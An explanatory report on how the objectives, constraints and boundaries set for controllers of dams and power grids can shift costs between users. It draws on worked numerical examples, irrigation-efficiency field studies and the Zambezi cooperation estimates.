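# Specifying objectives for AI controllers of shared water and power systems

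## What does a controller of a river or a grid decide?

Dams and power grids serve many people from a shared supply of water or network of wires. Every few minutes, hours or days, someone has to choose how much water to release from each reservoir and which power plants to run. Software often makes or prepares that choice. This software is called a controller, whether an engineer wrote its rules by hand or a learning algorithm found them. It works toward an objective, a quantity that its designers want to maximize or minimize, such as revenue from electricity or the amount of water that farms request but don't receive. The users of the system are all the people, districts, cities, countries and ecosystems that the controller's decisions affect. The objective usually doesn't cover all of them, and a controller that does its job well can still leave some of them worse off.

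### Storing and releasing water

A reservoir fills when the river brings more water than people need and empties when it brings less. The operator cannot choose the rain, only the release. Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *MORL4Water*, a toolkit for simulating managed rivers, write the bookkeeping as a mass balance:

v(t+1) = v(t) + q(t+1) − r(t+1)

Here v is the volume in the reservoir at the start of a period, q is the net inflow during it (river inflow and direct rain, minus evaporation and seepage) and r is the release. A reservoir that holds 500 million cubic metres, gains a net 80 million in a month and releases 100 million starts the next month with 480 million. Releasing more water in May increases the supply downstream that month but leaves less in the reservoir for August.

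Many dams still run on rules that engineers wrote long before machine learning existed. In *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues describe California's flood rules as fixed seasonal curves based on the size and timing of past floods. The curves generally require operators to release wet-season inflow to make room for a flood, which leaves less water stored for later use. Such a curve is already a controller in the sense used here, and it already sets a balance between the interests of people who fear floods and those of people who fear drought.

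### Dispatching power

A grid has much less storage than a river system. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, and batteries and pumped water can cover only part of a mismatch. Dispatch means deciding which generators run, and at what output, to meet demand. In the textbook version, the operator minimizes the total cost of generation, Σ cᵢ(gᵢ), where gᵢ is the output of plant i and cᵢ(gᵢ) is the cost of producing it. Total output has to equal demand plus losses, each plant has to stay between its minimum and maximum output, and the flow on each line has to stay within its capacity.

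The line limits can make power much more expensive. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts. A distant plant can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour and a local plant at $60. If the line into town can carry all 100 megawatts, the distant plant supplies everything for $2,000 an hour. If the line can carry only 70, the local plant must supply the other 30 and the bill rises to $3,200. Operators usually also keep some capacity in reserve so that the grid keeps running if any single line or plant suddenly fails (engineers call this the N-1 rule).

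The eastern half of North America shares one synchronized grid, but many operators run it, and each balances supply and demand in its own control area and schedules exchanges with its neighbours. PJM, one of the largest, runs the grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. An operator's dispatch software typically has detailed cost data for plants in the operator's own area and much less for plants elsewhere.

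### A decision that repeats

Rivers and grids both pose what researchers call a sequential decision problem. At each time step the controller receives a description of the situation, the state, and picks an action. The action and chance together produce the next state, and a reward, which is just a number, records how good the step was. A policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

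V = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

In this formula, the r's are rewards, not releases, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards.

Osika and colleagues build two simulated rivers in this form. In their Nile simulation, the controller makes 240 decisions, one a month for 20 years. Each decision consists of four numbers, which give the share of the maximum release that each outlet should let through. The run stops early if a reservoir empties or overflows. In their simulation of the Susquehanna, a river in the eastern United States, the controller acts every four hours for a year, or 2,190 times. Osika and colleagues keep a separate reward for each objective so that people can weigh the objectives afterwards.

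On a grid, the state might include demand, the output of each plant, the flow on each line and the charge in each battery. Earlier choices limit later ones because a large steam plant can need hours to start and a battery that discharged at noon is empty at dusk. Yin et al. (2026) divide control between two levels. Regional agents process power flows across the network and issue local price signals, and smaller controllers at the edge of the network act on those prices and on what they can observe nearby. They report lower dispatch costs, more solar power on the grid and a closer match between the day-ahead plan and real-time operation.

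Even the discount factor, γ, affects how a controller divides water or power between present and future users. With a monthly γ of 0.99, a harvest lost in the last month of a 20-year run weighs about 9 percent as much as the same harvest lost in the first. An engineer may choose γ to help the learning algorithm converge, without considering that it also gives less weight to future farmers' losses.

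### Objective, constraints and boundary

A user can drop out of this kind of model in several places, and the objective is only the most obvious.

A constraint is a limit that the controller has to respect regardless of its other objectives. Conowingo Dam on the Susquehanna, for example, must release minimum flows that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set to protect fish. The constraint guarantees the fish that minimum but gives the controller no reason to release more for them, so any extra water that has value in a turbine will be used when electricity prices are highest. In their simulation, Osika and colleagues instead turn the rule into an objective, an average shortage index for the controller to minimize, alongside five others for recreation, hydropower revenue and the water supply of Baltimore, the city of Chester and a nuclear plant. The fish can then benefit from a smaller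 shortage, but a policy can also accept a larger one in exchange for more revenue. Which treatment is better for the fish depends on how strict the minimum is and how much weight the shortage gets.

The boundary of the model determines which places and effects it includes. Ten countries use the Nile, but the four objectives in the simulated Nile cover only three of them. The objectives are irrigation shortfalls in Egypt and in Sudan, the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower in Ethiopia. A dam on the Blue Nile cannot take water from a country upstream of it on the White Nile, so leaving out the other seven countries is less serious than it sounds, at least for this decision. The omission in the Susquehanna model is more troubling. The river supplies half of the fresh water that reaches Chesapeake Bay, but none of the six objectives measures conditions in the bay. The minimum-flow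 index comes closest. Electricity customers are also left out, except through the PJM power prices that the model uses to calculate the dam's revenue. A release when power prices are high therefore counts as a gain for the dam, regardless of its effect on customers' bills.

### External cost, and three ways to fail a user

An external cost is a loss that a decision causes to someone whose interests the objective leaves out. Let Lⱼ(π) be the loss of user j under policy π, and let π₀ be the policy used for comparison. If the objective leaves out j's interests and Lⱼ(π) is larger than Lⱼ(π₀), the difference is an external cost of moving from π₀ to π. Economists use the related word externality for costs that fall outside a market transaction. The definition here is based on the objective instead, so it also covers a public dam that sells nothing. An external cost depends on the choice of π₀,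 which people dispute, and it does not imply that the decision was wrong, since the gains to others may be larger.

Users can lose for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep the reasons apart.

The simplest error is to leave a user out of the objective. If a dam's controller maximizes power revenue and its objective has no term for the fishery downstream, it will damage the fishery whenever doing so increases revenue.

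A user's interest is misstated when the objective has a term for it but the term measures the wrong thing. The Nile simulation measures Egypt's interest in the High Aswan Dam by counting the months in which the water is at or above the minimum level for generating power. A month that falls short by a few centimetres counts the same as one that falls short by ten metres, so the measure gives a controller no reason to limit the shortfall in a month it has already lost. Sudan is represented only by irrigation, although Osika and colleagues note that Sudan has come to see a possible benefit in steadier Blue Nile flows, which would reduce flooding. On the Susquehanna, recreation is measured by the number of peak-season weekend days with the water at or above 106.5 feet, so weekdays don't count. These shortcuts are reasonable in a benchmark, but in a working dam they would determine who gets water.

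Finally, a controller may perform poorly even on a fair and complete objective, because training stopped too early, the weather went outside the range of the training data, or someone made a coding error. In a mild example from the same simulations, most of the general-purpose learning algorithms produced worse sets of policies than the water specialists' own method on identical objectives.

The remedies differ, and fixing one problem can aggravate another. Better training helps when the controller is bad at its task. But it may well make matters worse when the objective omits someone, since a stronger optimizer finds more cases where that person's loss improves its score.

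Some losses come instead from the weights people give to competing aims. The Central Valley Project, a federal system of dams and canals in California, delivers an average of 7 million acre-feet (about 8.6 billion cubic metres) of water a year to about 3 million acres of farmland, 2 million city dwellers and 19 wildlife refuges, according to the National Academies' *Review of the Long-Term Operations of the Central Valley Project* (2026). *Rapid Structured Decision Making for Hypomesus Transpacificus (Delta Smelt)* reports an exercise in which four people weighted the competing aims for this water, including the survival of the delta smelt, a small fish in danger of extinction. No software controlled anything in the exercise. The three highest-ranked options were the best for water exports and for the cold water that salmon need, but the worst for the smelt. The smelt's survival was a separate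 aim in the calculation, but its weight was too small to prevent this result. People can see and argue about that choice of weights.

### Where AI is at work in late 2026

AI has spread through water and power organizations, but mostly in jobs other than control. PJM held a summit on AI on October 15, 2026. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, lists possible uses in forecasting, outage planning, operator training and checking how well plants follow dispatch. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." HyperQ, the tool already in use, reviews applications to connect new power plants. Khan says it saves staff time and speeds up connections.

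A forecast doesn't allocate water, but it changes what operators can do. USGS's *New AI tool forecasts drought 90 days ahead nationwide* describes predictions for more than 3,000 river gauges, which farmers, city water managers and boating businesses can use for their own purposes. A dam operator with a good forecast has more power over other people than a farmer does. In California, a programme of forecast-informed reservoir operations lets operators keep water that the old seasonal curves would make them release, if no big storm is forecast. Human operators make the decision, and the programme's own account mentions better forecasts but not AI. A forecast from a machine-learning model could be used in the same way.

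Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (2026) estimates that 20 large reservoirs could provide about 315,000 more acre-feet of water a year, worth $100 million to $200 million. The dollar figure counts water for farms and cities. Tom Corringham, the UC San Diego economist who led the study, calls it conservative because it leaves out recreation, power generation, fisheries and flood management. This assumes that the missing items are gains. Some may be, but holding more water behind a dam in winter leaves less for the river below, and the researchers recommend studying environmental effects at each reservoir. The programme treats flood risk as a constraint, aiming to raise supply without increasing the risk, so the benefit total includes no gains for people on the floodplain.

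Planning tools work on a scale of years. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connecting new plants. For water, Virginia Tech's *AI Model Helps Balance Water Needs For Farms And Semiconductor Growth* (2026) presents a model of all 50 US states that estimates, for example, how a new chip factory in Arizona would affect irrigation in neighbouring states. The model produces recommendations for each state's policymakers but does not control any water system. It weighs gains to farms and chip factories alongside indicators of water stress. Because it covers every state, it can account for harm that one state causes another, which most tools do not attempt. It apparently stops at the national border, although the Colorado River, one of the shared basins the university mentions, continues into Mexico.

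Advice to operators comes closer to the decision. The Limpopo basin in southern Africa covers parts of four countries and supports 18 million people. The International Water Management Institute (IWMI), a research organization, built a digital replica of the basin with the four countries' joint river commission and added WaterCopilot, an assistant that answers questions in plain language. WaterTechOnline's *AI-powered tools to manage water in Africa* describes managers asking it about reservoir levels and the flows that the river's ecosystems need. WaterCopilot has no objective like a dam controller's and doesn't calculate anyone's gains. Its influence depends on what the database covers and who asks the questions. Technical staff from all four countries, including Mozambique, which is downstream, chose the first scenarios for a related modelling project.

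In Jiaxing, in eastern China, an assistant named Qihang helps human dispatchers handle faults on the local grid. China Daily (2025) reports that it cut the time spent looking up information by 30 percent and made critical operations more than 40 percent more efficient. Both improvements benefit the control room, and customers may benefit too if their power comes back sooner.

One reason for the caution is that few utilities can check such systems after the fact. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use, and New York has audited its utilities' reliance on AI.

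There are few documented cases of direct control, and most are narrow. CGTN's *China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (2025) reports that software now runs the generating units at a gas-fired power station in Shanghai from start-up through load changes to shutdown, without human intervention. The software controls only that plant and does not choose which plants on the grid run, so it has little scope to move costs between regions.

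The clearest case of a learned controller choosing between users is in Xinchang County, also in eastern China. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a dispatch agent built with reinforcement learning. On June 12, 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local network. The agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and changed the operating mode of five lines, and the reverse flow stopped. Xinhua does not say whether a person approved the commands.

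The company measures success by the local use of renewable energy, which rose about 32 percent from the year before. This is weak evidence that the agent helped, since a county that is adding solar panels could see a rise without it. Hydropower is also renewable, and the report does not explain how the figure treats the output of the units that stopped. It also gives no figures for the hydropower owners' lost sales or for the effects on the river. When a turbine stops, the water either stays behind the dam or passes by another route, and the difference matters to anyone downstream who relies on the flow.

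*新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026), a Chinese science-news report, describes a proposal from South China University of Technology for wider AI control of power grids, which would bring language-model agents into control rooms in three stages. The agents would start with single tasks such as forecasting and fault analysis, then work across several control desks, and finally carry out dispatch from end to end under human supervision. The design restricts them to a set of safe actions, defined by power-flow limits, the N-1 rule, equipment ratings and a human right to take over. These constraints protect the grid, but an irrigation district downstream of a hydropower plant would need other protection.

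## How does serving one region shift costs to another?

An external cost can be much larger than the gain that causes it, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### One river, two regions

Suppose a river carries 100 units of water a year past an upstream region and then a downstream one, and each region gains B(x) = 10x − 0.05x² million dollars from consuming x units. Consumed water evaporates, enters the crop or otherwise leaves the river, so the downstream region can consume only what the upstream region doesn't. The value of one more unit is 10 − 0.1x million dollars. The first units are worth almost $10 million each because they go to the most valuable uses, and the hundredth is worth almost nothing.

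Suppose the upstream controller maximizes only the upstream region's gain. It takes water as long as another unit adds anything, so it takes all 100 units. Upstream gains 500 and downstream gains 0. A controller that maximized the sum of the two gains would give each region 50 units, because at that split another unit is worth the same in either region. Each region would then gain 375, for a total of 750.

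When upstream takes everything, it gains 125 compared with this joint optimum, and downstream loses 375. The imbalance is greatest for the hundredth unit, which adds 0.05 upstream but would be worth 9.95 as the first unit downstream, a benefit the upstream objective leaves out.

A controller that optimized less thoroughly could do much less damage. If it stopped at 90 units, upstream would still gain 495, and downstream would gain 95 from the remaining 10. A minimum-flow rule has a similar effect. If the controller must let 20 units pass, it will pass only those 20, so upstream gains 480 and downstream 180. That recovers 160 of the 250 that the two regions together lose when upstream takes everything.

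### Charging for the loss

Another remedy is to make the upstream controller count the downstream loss as its own. When upstream consumes x units, downstream loses

D(x) = B(100) − B(100 − x) = 0.05x²

compared with having the whole river. The marginal loss, which is the harm from one more unit, is 0.1x. If upstream pays this amount for each additional unit, its controller maximizes 10x − 0.05x² − 0.05x². The slope of that expression is 10 − 0.2x, which reaches zero at x = 50, the joint optimum. Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, after the economist Arthur Pigou.

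A flat price can produce the same division of water. The marginal loss at the joint optimum is 5, so a controller charged 5 for every unit also stops at 50. Upstream then pays 250 in total, compared with 125 under the rising charge. No actual payment is needed, because an engineer can subtract D(x) from the controller's score instead. Who should pay whom depends on what each region is entitled to, which this calculation doesn't determine.

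Estimating D(x) is the hard part in practice. Someone who measured the marginal loss while upstream was taking the whole river would get 10 per unit. At a flat price of 10, the controller would take nothing, and upstream would be the region with a gain of 0. The designer therefore has to know what downstream would gain over a range of flows, including flows downstream may not have received for decades.

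### Harm that the yearly volume doesn't show

So far the example has treated the river as one yearly quantity. A hydropower dam consumes little water, apart from evaporation off its reservoir, but it can still do a lot of harm.

Serving one region can mean delivering water to another at the wrong time. Suppose the downstream region irrigates only in summer and receives 50 units of water in summer and 50 in winter. The dam's owner wants more electricity for winter heating, so the controller moves 30 units of the summer release to winter. The downstream region still receives 100 units a year, but its summer gain falls from 375 to 180.

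More variable flow does harm even when the average stays the same. A region that consumes 50 units of water every year gains 375 a year. If it gets 20 units one year and 80 the next, it gains 180 and then 480, an average of 330, because the dry year hurts more than the wet year helps. The real loss can be larger, since an orchard that dies in the dry year doesn't recover in the wet one. A dam that follows power prices can also strand fish by raising and lowering the river within a day, even if the day's total flow doesn't change.

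Water quality can get worse too, because evaporation removes water and leaves the salt. If upstream farms consume 36 of 100 units and all the salt drains back to the river, the remaining 64 units are 56 percent saltier than before. Field drainage can also carry fertilizer.

Finally, a dam can move a flood from one town to another. Suppose a storm sends 70 units of water down the main river on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, while a tributary that joins it below the dam adds 20 and then 60. If the dam doesn't hold any water back, a town below the junction gets 90 units each day, which its channel can carry because its capacity is 100. If a controller instead releases 50 units each day to protect a town just below the dam, the lower town gets 70 units on Monday and 110 on Tuesday, when it floods.

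An agreement that guaranteed the downstream region a yearly volume of water would still allow the winter release and the flood. If it guaranteed only an average, it would also allow the swings between years. An objective that accounts for the downstream region only with a term for yearly volume has the same gaps.

### Where the saved water comes from

Irrigation complicates even the yearly volume, because farms return part of the water they take. Suppose a district on the 100-unit river diverts 50 units through old canals and floods its fields. Crops and evaporation consume 60 percent of the diverted water. The rest is return flow, which drains back to the river or aquifer and can be used again. The district then installs modern equipment, diverts less and consumes 90 percent of what it diverts.

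| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 50 | 40 |
| Consumed | 30 | 36 |
| Return flow | 20 | 4 |
| Left for users downstream | 70 | 64 |

The district can truthfully report that it cut its diversions by a fifth, but users downstream have 6 units less. Only the stretch of river between the district's intake and its drains has more water, 60 units instead of 50. To leave downstream users as well off as before, the district would have to cut its diversions by a third, to 33.3 units, since 90 percent of 33.3 is 30.

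The upgrade may still be worthwhile. With the benefit function from the two-region example, the district gains about 40 and downstream users lose about 20, so the total benefit rises. The downstream loss is still an external cost, and a government that subsidized the upgrade to leave more water for others would have left them with less.

Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, give typical values for where irrigation water goes. With surface irrigation, such as flooding a field, crops take up about 50 percent, 20 percent evaporates without benefit and 30 percent returns to rivers and aquifers. With drip lines, which deliver water through small outlets near the roots, the shares are 90, 5 and 5 percent. They describe the ranges behind these values as their own judgment, and real values vary with soil, crop and weather.

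At these percentages, whether drip irrigation leaves more water for others depends on how much the farmer applies after the switch. A field that receives 100 units by flooding consumes 70 of them through crop use and evaporation. If the farmer installs drip lines and gives the crop the same 50 units as before, the field needs only about 56 units and consumes about 53. That leaves 17 more units for others, much less than the 44-unit drop in water applied. If the farmer keeps using all 100 units, on more land or thirstier crops, consumption rises to 95 and others have 25 fewer.

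### What farmers did after upgrading

Field evidence can show which of these outcomes is more common, but it comes from farms where people chose the crops and equipment, and none of it involves a learned controller.

The broadest count comes from *Agricultural water saving through technologies* (Pérez-Blanco, Loch and colleagues, 2021), a review of 230 case studies of drip lines, sprinklers, canal lining and similar upgrades. The upgrade reduced the water available elsewhere in 70.4 percent of cases, saved water in 11.2 percent, made no significant difference in 12.5 percent and had ambiguous effects in the rest. The margin between reductions and savings is wide, but these are not all measured outcomes, because the review included studies of an idealized regulator's choices alongside studies of farmers. Counting cases also gives a small district the same weight as a large basin.

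Kansas has unusually good data because the state records how much water each irrigation well pumps. Pfeiffer and Lin (2010), in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?*, used records from about 20,000 wells a year from 1996 to 2005. Many farmers were then refitting their centre pivots, long sprinkler arms that rotate around a field, with dropped nozzles, which hang just above the crop and lose less water to drift and evaporation. Public programmes paid up to 75 percent of the cost of new equipment.

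With crop choice held constant, wells that fed dropped nozzles pumped 11 acre-feet a year less than wells that fed flooded fields (the average well pumped 129). But farmers with the efficient equipment also planted about 26 more acres of corn, which needs a lot of water. When Pfeiffer and Lin included these crop changes, they found that the efficient systems increased pumping.

Farmers who already planned to grow more corn might have been the ones who bought the new nozzles. To deal with this, Pfeiffer and Lin compared counties that received different amounts of subsidy money, assuming that the money affected crops only through the equipment it bought. They can't test that assumption with their data. They estimated that a 1 percent increase in the share of land under dropped nozzles raised pumping by 1.7 percent, relative to standard centre pivots. For an average county, they convert this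 into 8,800 more acre-feet a year from about 3,300 more acres of dropped nozzles. That is 2.7 extra acre-feet per converted acre, which is hard to believe because it is about three times what an average irrigated acre in these counties received in total. The direction of the effect has better support. The journal version, by Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), also concludes that the conversion increased groundwater extraction, partly through changes in crops.

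A later analysis of Kansas wells, *Growing farms and groundwater depletion in the Kansas High Plains*, finds a similar offset. Doubling a farm's irrigated land reduced pumping by 2 to 5 percent when technology and management stayed the same. But larger farms also switched irrigation technology, which turned the reduction into a slight overall increase.

The study with the cleanest design is a randomized trial in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. *Efficient irrigation and water conservation* (2023) reports that researchers offered a subsidy for drip irrigation to one group of well owners but not to a comparable group. Three years later, those offered the subsidy grew more fruit and vegetables, earned higher profits and passed more of their groundwater to neighbouring plots, mostly by selling it. Both groups pumped the same amount, because electricity rationing limited how long anyone could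 run a pump. The neighbours who bought the water clearly benefited, but the subsidy saved no groundwater, and the aquifer may have been left with less if less of the pumped water soaked back down.

Farmers on the Henrys Fork of the Snake River in Idaho switched from flood irrigation to sprinklers over several decades. Morrisett, Van Kirk and colleagues studied the change in *The irrigation efficiency trap* (2023), using 20 interviews with irrigators, aerial and satellite images, and stream measurements from 1978 to 2022. Average yearly diversions fell by 311 million cubic metres, or 23 percent, between 1978–2000 and 2001–2022. Return flow to the river fell by 299 million, so the net amount leaving the watershed through irrigation barely changed, from 1,052 to 1,041 million cubic metres a year.

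About 96 percent of the apparent saving was water that used to return to the river. Natural flow was 15 percent lower in the later period, which accounts for some of the drop in diversions, though the statistical models adjust for water supply. Morrisett and colleagues infer that crops consumed more water, but they did not measure this directly; the net figure also includes water that seeped into the regional aquifer. The farmers had brought no new land into production, and some said the saved water let them harvest an extra crop.

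The timing of the river's flow also changed, with the studied stretches receiving about 11 cubic metres a second less return flow in midsummer, when rivers run low. Water that travels underground can also reach a river cooler than the surface water, which helps fish. Some of the harm was local. In one part of the valley, farmers used to raise the water table until it reached the roots of their crops. According to the interviews, one farmer switched to sprinklers around 1980, the water table dropped and the method stopped working for the neighbours, who had to switch too.

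### When an upgrade does save water

The case for efficient irrigation is strong where nobody could have used the return flow. If the district in the table drains straight into the sea or into salty groundwater, none of the 50 units it diverts before the upgrade come back, so 50 remain for others. After the upgrade, it diverts 40 and 60 remain, so every unit it stops diverting is saved. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues accept this argument, but 214 of their 230 studies concern places where others could reuse the return flow.

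Upgrades can also save water by reducing evaporation. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues cite modern centre pivots that release water close to the soil and can maintain production with about 20 percent less water. The saving reaches other users only if the farm's supply also falls by 20 percent. A farmer who keeps the full supply can use it to irrigate more land.

Jim Butler of the Kansas Geological Survey says in Sunflower State Radio's *Kansas Geological Survey says 18% to 32% cut in groundwater pumping* (2023) that efficient technology has to come with a binding agreement to pump less. In the Sheridan 6 district of north-western Kansas, farmers agreed to a limit of 55 inches of water per acre over five years, about 20 percent below their earlier use. They could use more in a dry year and less in a wet one. A presentation on AgManager.info puts the cut in groundwater use at 34 percent. According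 to K-State Research and Extension (2023), the water table used to fall by two to three feet a year and now falls by two to three inches. Neither source compares these figures with another district's, so wetter weather could explain part of the change.

The level of the cap and the quantity it limits both matter. Electricity rationing in Andhra Pradesh effectively capped pumping, but the cap was not lowered when farmers installed drip irrigation, so it saved no water. In the table's example, a 40-unit cap on diversions would allow the upgrade that reduces downstream supply by 6 units, while a 30-unit cap on consumption would prevent it. Grafton and colleagues contrast water rights in the western United States that count extraction minus return flow with Australian rights that count gross extraction. They judge that Australia's efforts to recover water for the environment have been neither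 sufficient nor cost-effective.

Enforcing a cap on water consumption requires measuring consumption, which meters on canals and pumps can't do but satellites increasingly can. Ji, Senay and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating agricultural irrigation water consumption for the High Plains aquifer region*, used satellite-based models to estimate how much irrigation water evaporated or passed through crops. This came to 57 percent of withdrawals across the aquifer region and 74 percent in western Kansas. They did not test whether upgrades save water, but estimates like these would let a regulator see when a district's consumption rises even as its pumping falls.

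Utah State University's *Balancing Agricultural Water Efficiency With Healthy Groundwater and Streamflows* describes farmers in the Teton River basin, next to the Henrys Fork, who deliberately irrigate inefficiently in spring. They flood their fields while the river is high, then use sprinklers later in the season. The spring water seeps into the ground and can flow back to the river underground. A controller penalized for all applied water would learn to avoid the spring flooding.

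### What learned irrigation controllers optimize

Most recent reinforcement-learning irrigation controllers manage a single simulated field. *NDRL* (Xu and He, 2025) presents one for cotton in Xinjiang, north-western China. Xu and He calibrated a widely used crop simulator, DSSAT, with field trials from 2023 and 2024 and trained two linked agents on it. One agent chooses rough amounts of water and nitrogen fertilizer for two of the season's 12 dates at a time, and the other adjusts the amounts for each date.

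The adjusting agent's reward starts with the cotton yield. Above-average irrigation adds a bonus when the crop is short of water and subtracts a penalty when it has enough. Nitrogen has similar terms. The agent that makes the rough choices receives a large penalty (−5,370) if the season's irrigation reaches 537 millimetres or its nitrogen reaches 250 kilograms per hectare, the amounts used in the field trial.

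The reward has no term for anyone outside the farm, and it omits drainage, the level of the aquifer, salt and the nitrogen that washes out of the soil. The irrigation limit comes closest to protecting others, since applying less water can leave more for them. But the limit matches what the farm was already using and takes no account of what the basin can spare. Even in simulation, Xu and He's result for 2024 exceeds the nitrogen limit, using 264 kilograms per hectare.

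In the simulator, the controller applied 501 millimetres of water in 2023 and 488 in 2024, which was 7 and 9 percent less than in the field trial, and raised yields by 9 and 7 percent. Xu and He report this as higher water productivity, which they define as yield divided by the volume of irrigation water. That measure counts applied water, but the field might still consume more. In a hypothetical example, if the cotton and soil consumed 80 percent of the water in the field trial and 90 percent under the controller, consumption in 2024 would rise from 430 to 439 millimetres while applied water fell by 9 percent. Nothing in the reward would discourage such a change. Whether it would hurt anyone depends on where the farm's drainage goes, which Xu and He do not discuss.

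Earlier controllers seem to have the same gap. Xu and He describe previous work on cotton, on rice with weather forecasts, and on joint control of water and fertilizer. By their account, these systems directly penalize irrigation and fertilizer use. A penalty on irrigation discourages water use, but it is the same for water that evaporates as for water that drains back to a neighbour's well.

The simulations also can't show how the farmer would respond, because they keep the field and the crop fixed. Pfeiffer and Lin did the same in the step where efficient equipment appeared to reduce pumping. Pumping in Kansas increased because of what farmers planted after adopting the equipment. A controller that makes irrigated cotton more profitable gives its owner the same reason to plant more of it.

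Existing models are enough to add a term for outsiders, at least for one field. DSSAT already calculates evapotranspiration and drainage, so a designer could charge the controller for the water it consumes instead of the water it applies. Suppose the district in the table faces the price of 5 per unit from the two-region example. After the upgrade, a charge on diversions falls from 250 to 200, which rewards the district for leaving downstream users with less, while a charge on consumption rises from 150 to 180.

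## How large are the shifted costs in river basins?

In the two-region example, the downstream region lost 375, but the joint loss was only 250. Studies of real rivers usually report the joint loss, which economists call the cost of non-cooperation. The joint loss can be small even when one country shifts a very large cost to another.

Researchers estimate the shifted costs by simulating a basin at least twice, once with each country operating its dams for its own benefit and once with a single plan for everyone. None of the evidence below comes from learned controllers, because conventional optimization software makes the decisions in the simulations and people operate the real dams.

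### Four dams on the Zambezi

Eight countries share the Zambezi basin in southern Africa. Zambia has two large reservoirs, Itezhitezhi and Kafue Gorge, on a tributary. Zambia and Zimbabwe jointly manage a third, Kariba, on the main river. A fourth, Cahora Bassa, is further downstream in Mozambique, above a delta whose wetlands depend on a yearly flood. *Assessing the value of cooperation and information exchange* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2013) estimates what the basin loses when these dams operate independently. The details below come from a version of the study in Giuliani's doctoral thesis, *Agent–based water resources management in complex decision–making contexts* (2013).

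The model has six agents, each representing one interest. Five are hydropower plants, and the sixth is the delta, which makes no decisions. The agents form three groups, each running its own part of the river. Zambia operates its two reservoirs to produce power at Kafue Gorge, a joint authority operates Kariba for power, and Mozambique operates Cahora Bassa for power and for the delta. The delta's objective is to reduce the average shortfall below a flow of 7,000 cubic metres a second in February and March. Each month, a controller uses a forecast of inflows to plan the next three months of releases. Giuliani ran the model on river flows from 1974 to 1980.

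Without cooperation, each group pursues its own objectives and sees only its own reservoirs, so Mozambique has to treat the water arriving from upstream as random. With information exchange, the groups still pursue their own objectives, but they tell each other what those are and share their river data, so Mozambique can work out what the upstream dams will release and plan for it. Under full cooperation, one controller runs all four reservoirs for all the objectives.

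Each setting allows many policies, depending on how much weight power gets relative to the delta. Giuliani chose one compromise from each setting, the policy closest to an unattainable ideal in which every objective reaches its best value.

| | No cooperation | Information exchange | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at Kafue Gorge (TWh a year) | 7.67 | 7.67 | 7.63 |
| Power at Kariba (TWh a year) | 10.45 | 10.45 | 8.51 |
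| Power at Cahora Bassa (TWh a year) | 14.56 | 14.40 | 16.42 |
| Shortfall in the delta (m³ a second) | 2,178 | 1,916 | 1,689 |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours, worth $80 million at the study's electricity price. Giuliani also prices the delta's shortfall at about $108,000 a year for each cubic metre per second. At these prices, the basin's total benefit is $2.37 billion a year without cooperation. Information exchange adds $15.7 million and full cooperation another $28.2 million, a combined gain of less than 2 percent.

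The table shows a transfer much larger than that small gain. In a move from information exchange to full cooperation, Kariba loses power worth about $155 million a year and Cahora Bassa gains about $162 million. In the opposite direction, the upstream operators gain about $158 million by pursuing only their own interests, and Mozambique loses about $186 million, including about $25 million for the delta. The cost shifted to Mozambique is therefore more than six times the joint loss reported in the study.

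Cahora Bassa's extra revenue would exceed the upstream losses by only about $3 million, and the delta would get a better flood with almost no loss of power production. But Kariba's owners have no financial reason to accept this plan unless someone pays them.

These figures depend heavily on the delta's price, which Giuliani derived from the power that the whole basin gives up to reduce the shortfall, not from what the flood is worth to people who fish and farm there. Published values for wetlands range from $100 to $1,000 a hectare, or about $17,000 to $171,000 for each cubic metre a second. At the lowest value, the information-exchange policy in the table would be worse than no cooperation, because Mozambique would give up $13 million of power for an improvement worth about $4.5 million. Mozambique would presumably choose a different policy in that case.

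The power figures are uncertain too. The model's plants produce more electricity than the real ones have, and when Giuliani corrected for this, the value of full cooperation doubled to $58.4 million a year. The value of information barely changed, at $14.7 million.

Knowing the upstream plans helped the delta much more than it helped power production. It increased Mozambique's power output by 0.27 percent when power was the country's only objective, and reduced the delta's shortfall by 12 percent when the delta was the only objective. Neither gain left the upstream operators worse off, which makes information exchange easier to agree on than a joint plan.

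Joint control would still leave a hard choice between power and the delta's flood. A single controller that maximized only power would produce 34.03 TWh a year and leave the flood 3,143 cubic metres a second short. Serving only the delta would cut the shortfall to 703 cubic metres a second but reduce output by almost 5 TWh a year, worth about $400 million.

River flow in the real delta also fell substantially. Giuliani cites measurements showing that average flow from February to April was 64 percent lower in 1974–1999, after Cahora Bassa was finished, than in 1930–1974. Rainfall also differed between the two periods, so the dams may not have caused the whole drop.

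### Why other estimates are larger

*The cost of noncooperation in international river basins* (Tilmant and Kinzelbach, 2012) puts the average cost for the Zambezi at $350 million a year, or 10 percent of the system's benefits. This is about eight times the total gain in Giuliani's main results, largely because the two studies compare different things. Tilmant and Kinzelbach include irrigated farming, which Giuliani's model leaves out, and they analyse a basin where countries plan major new projects.

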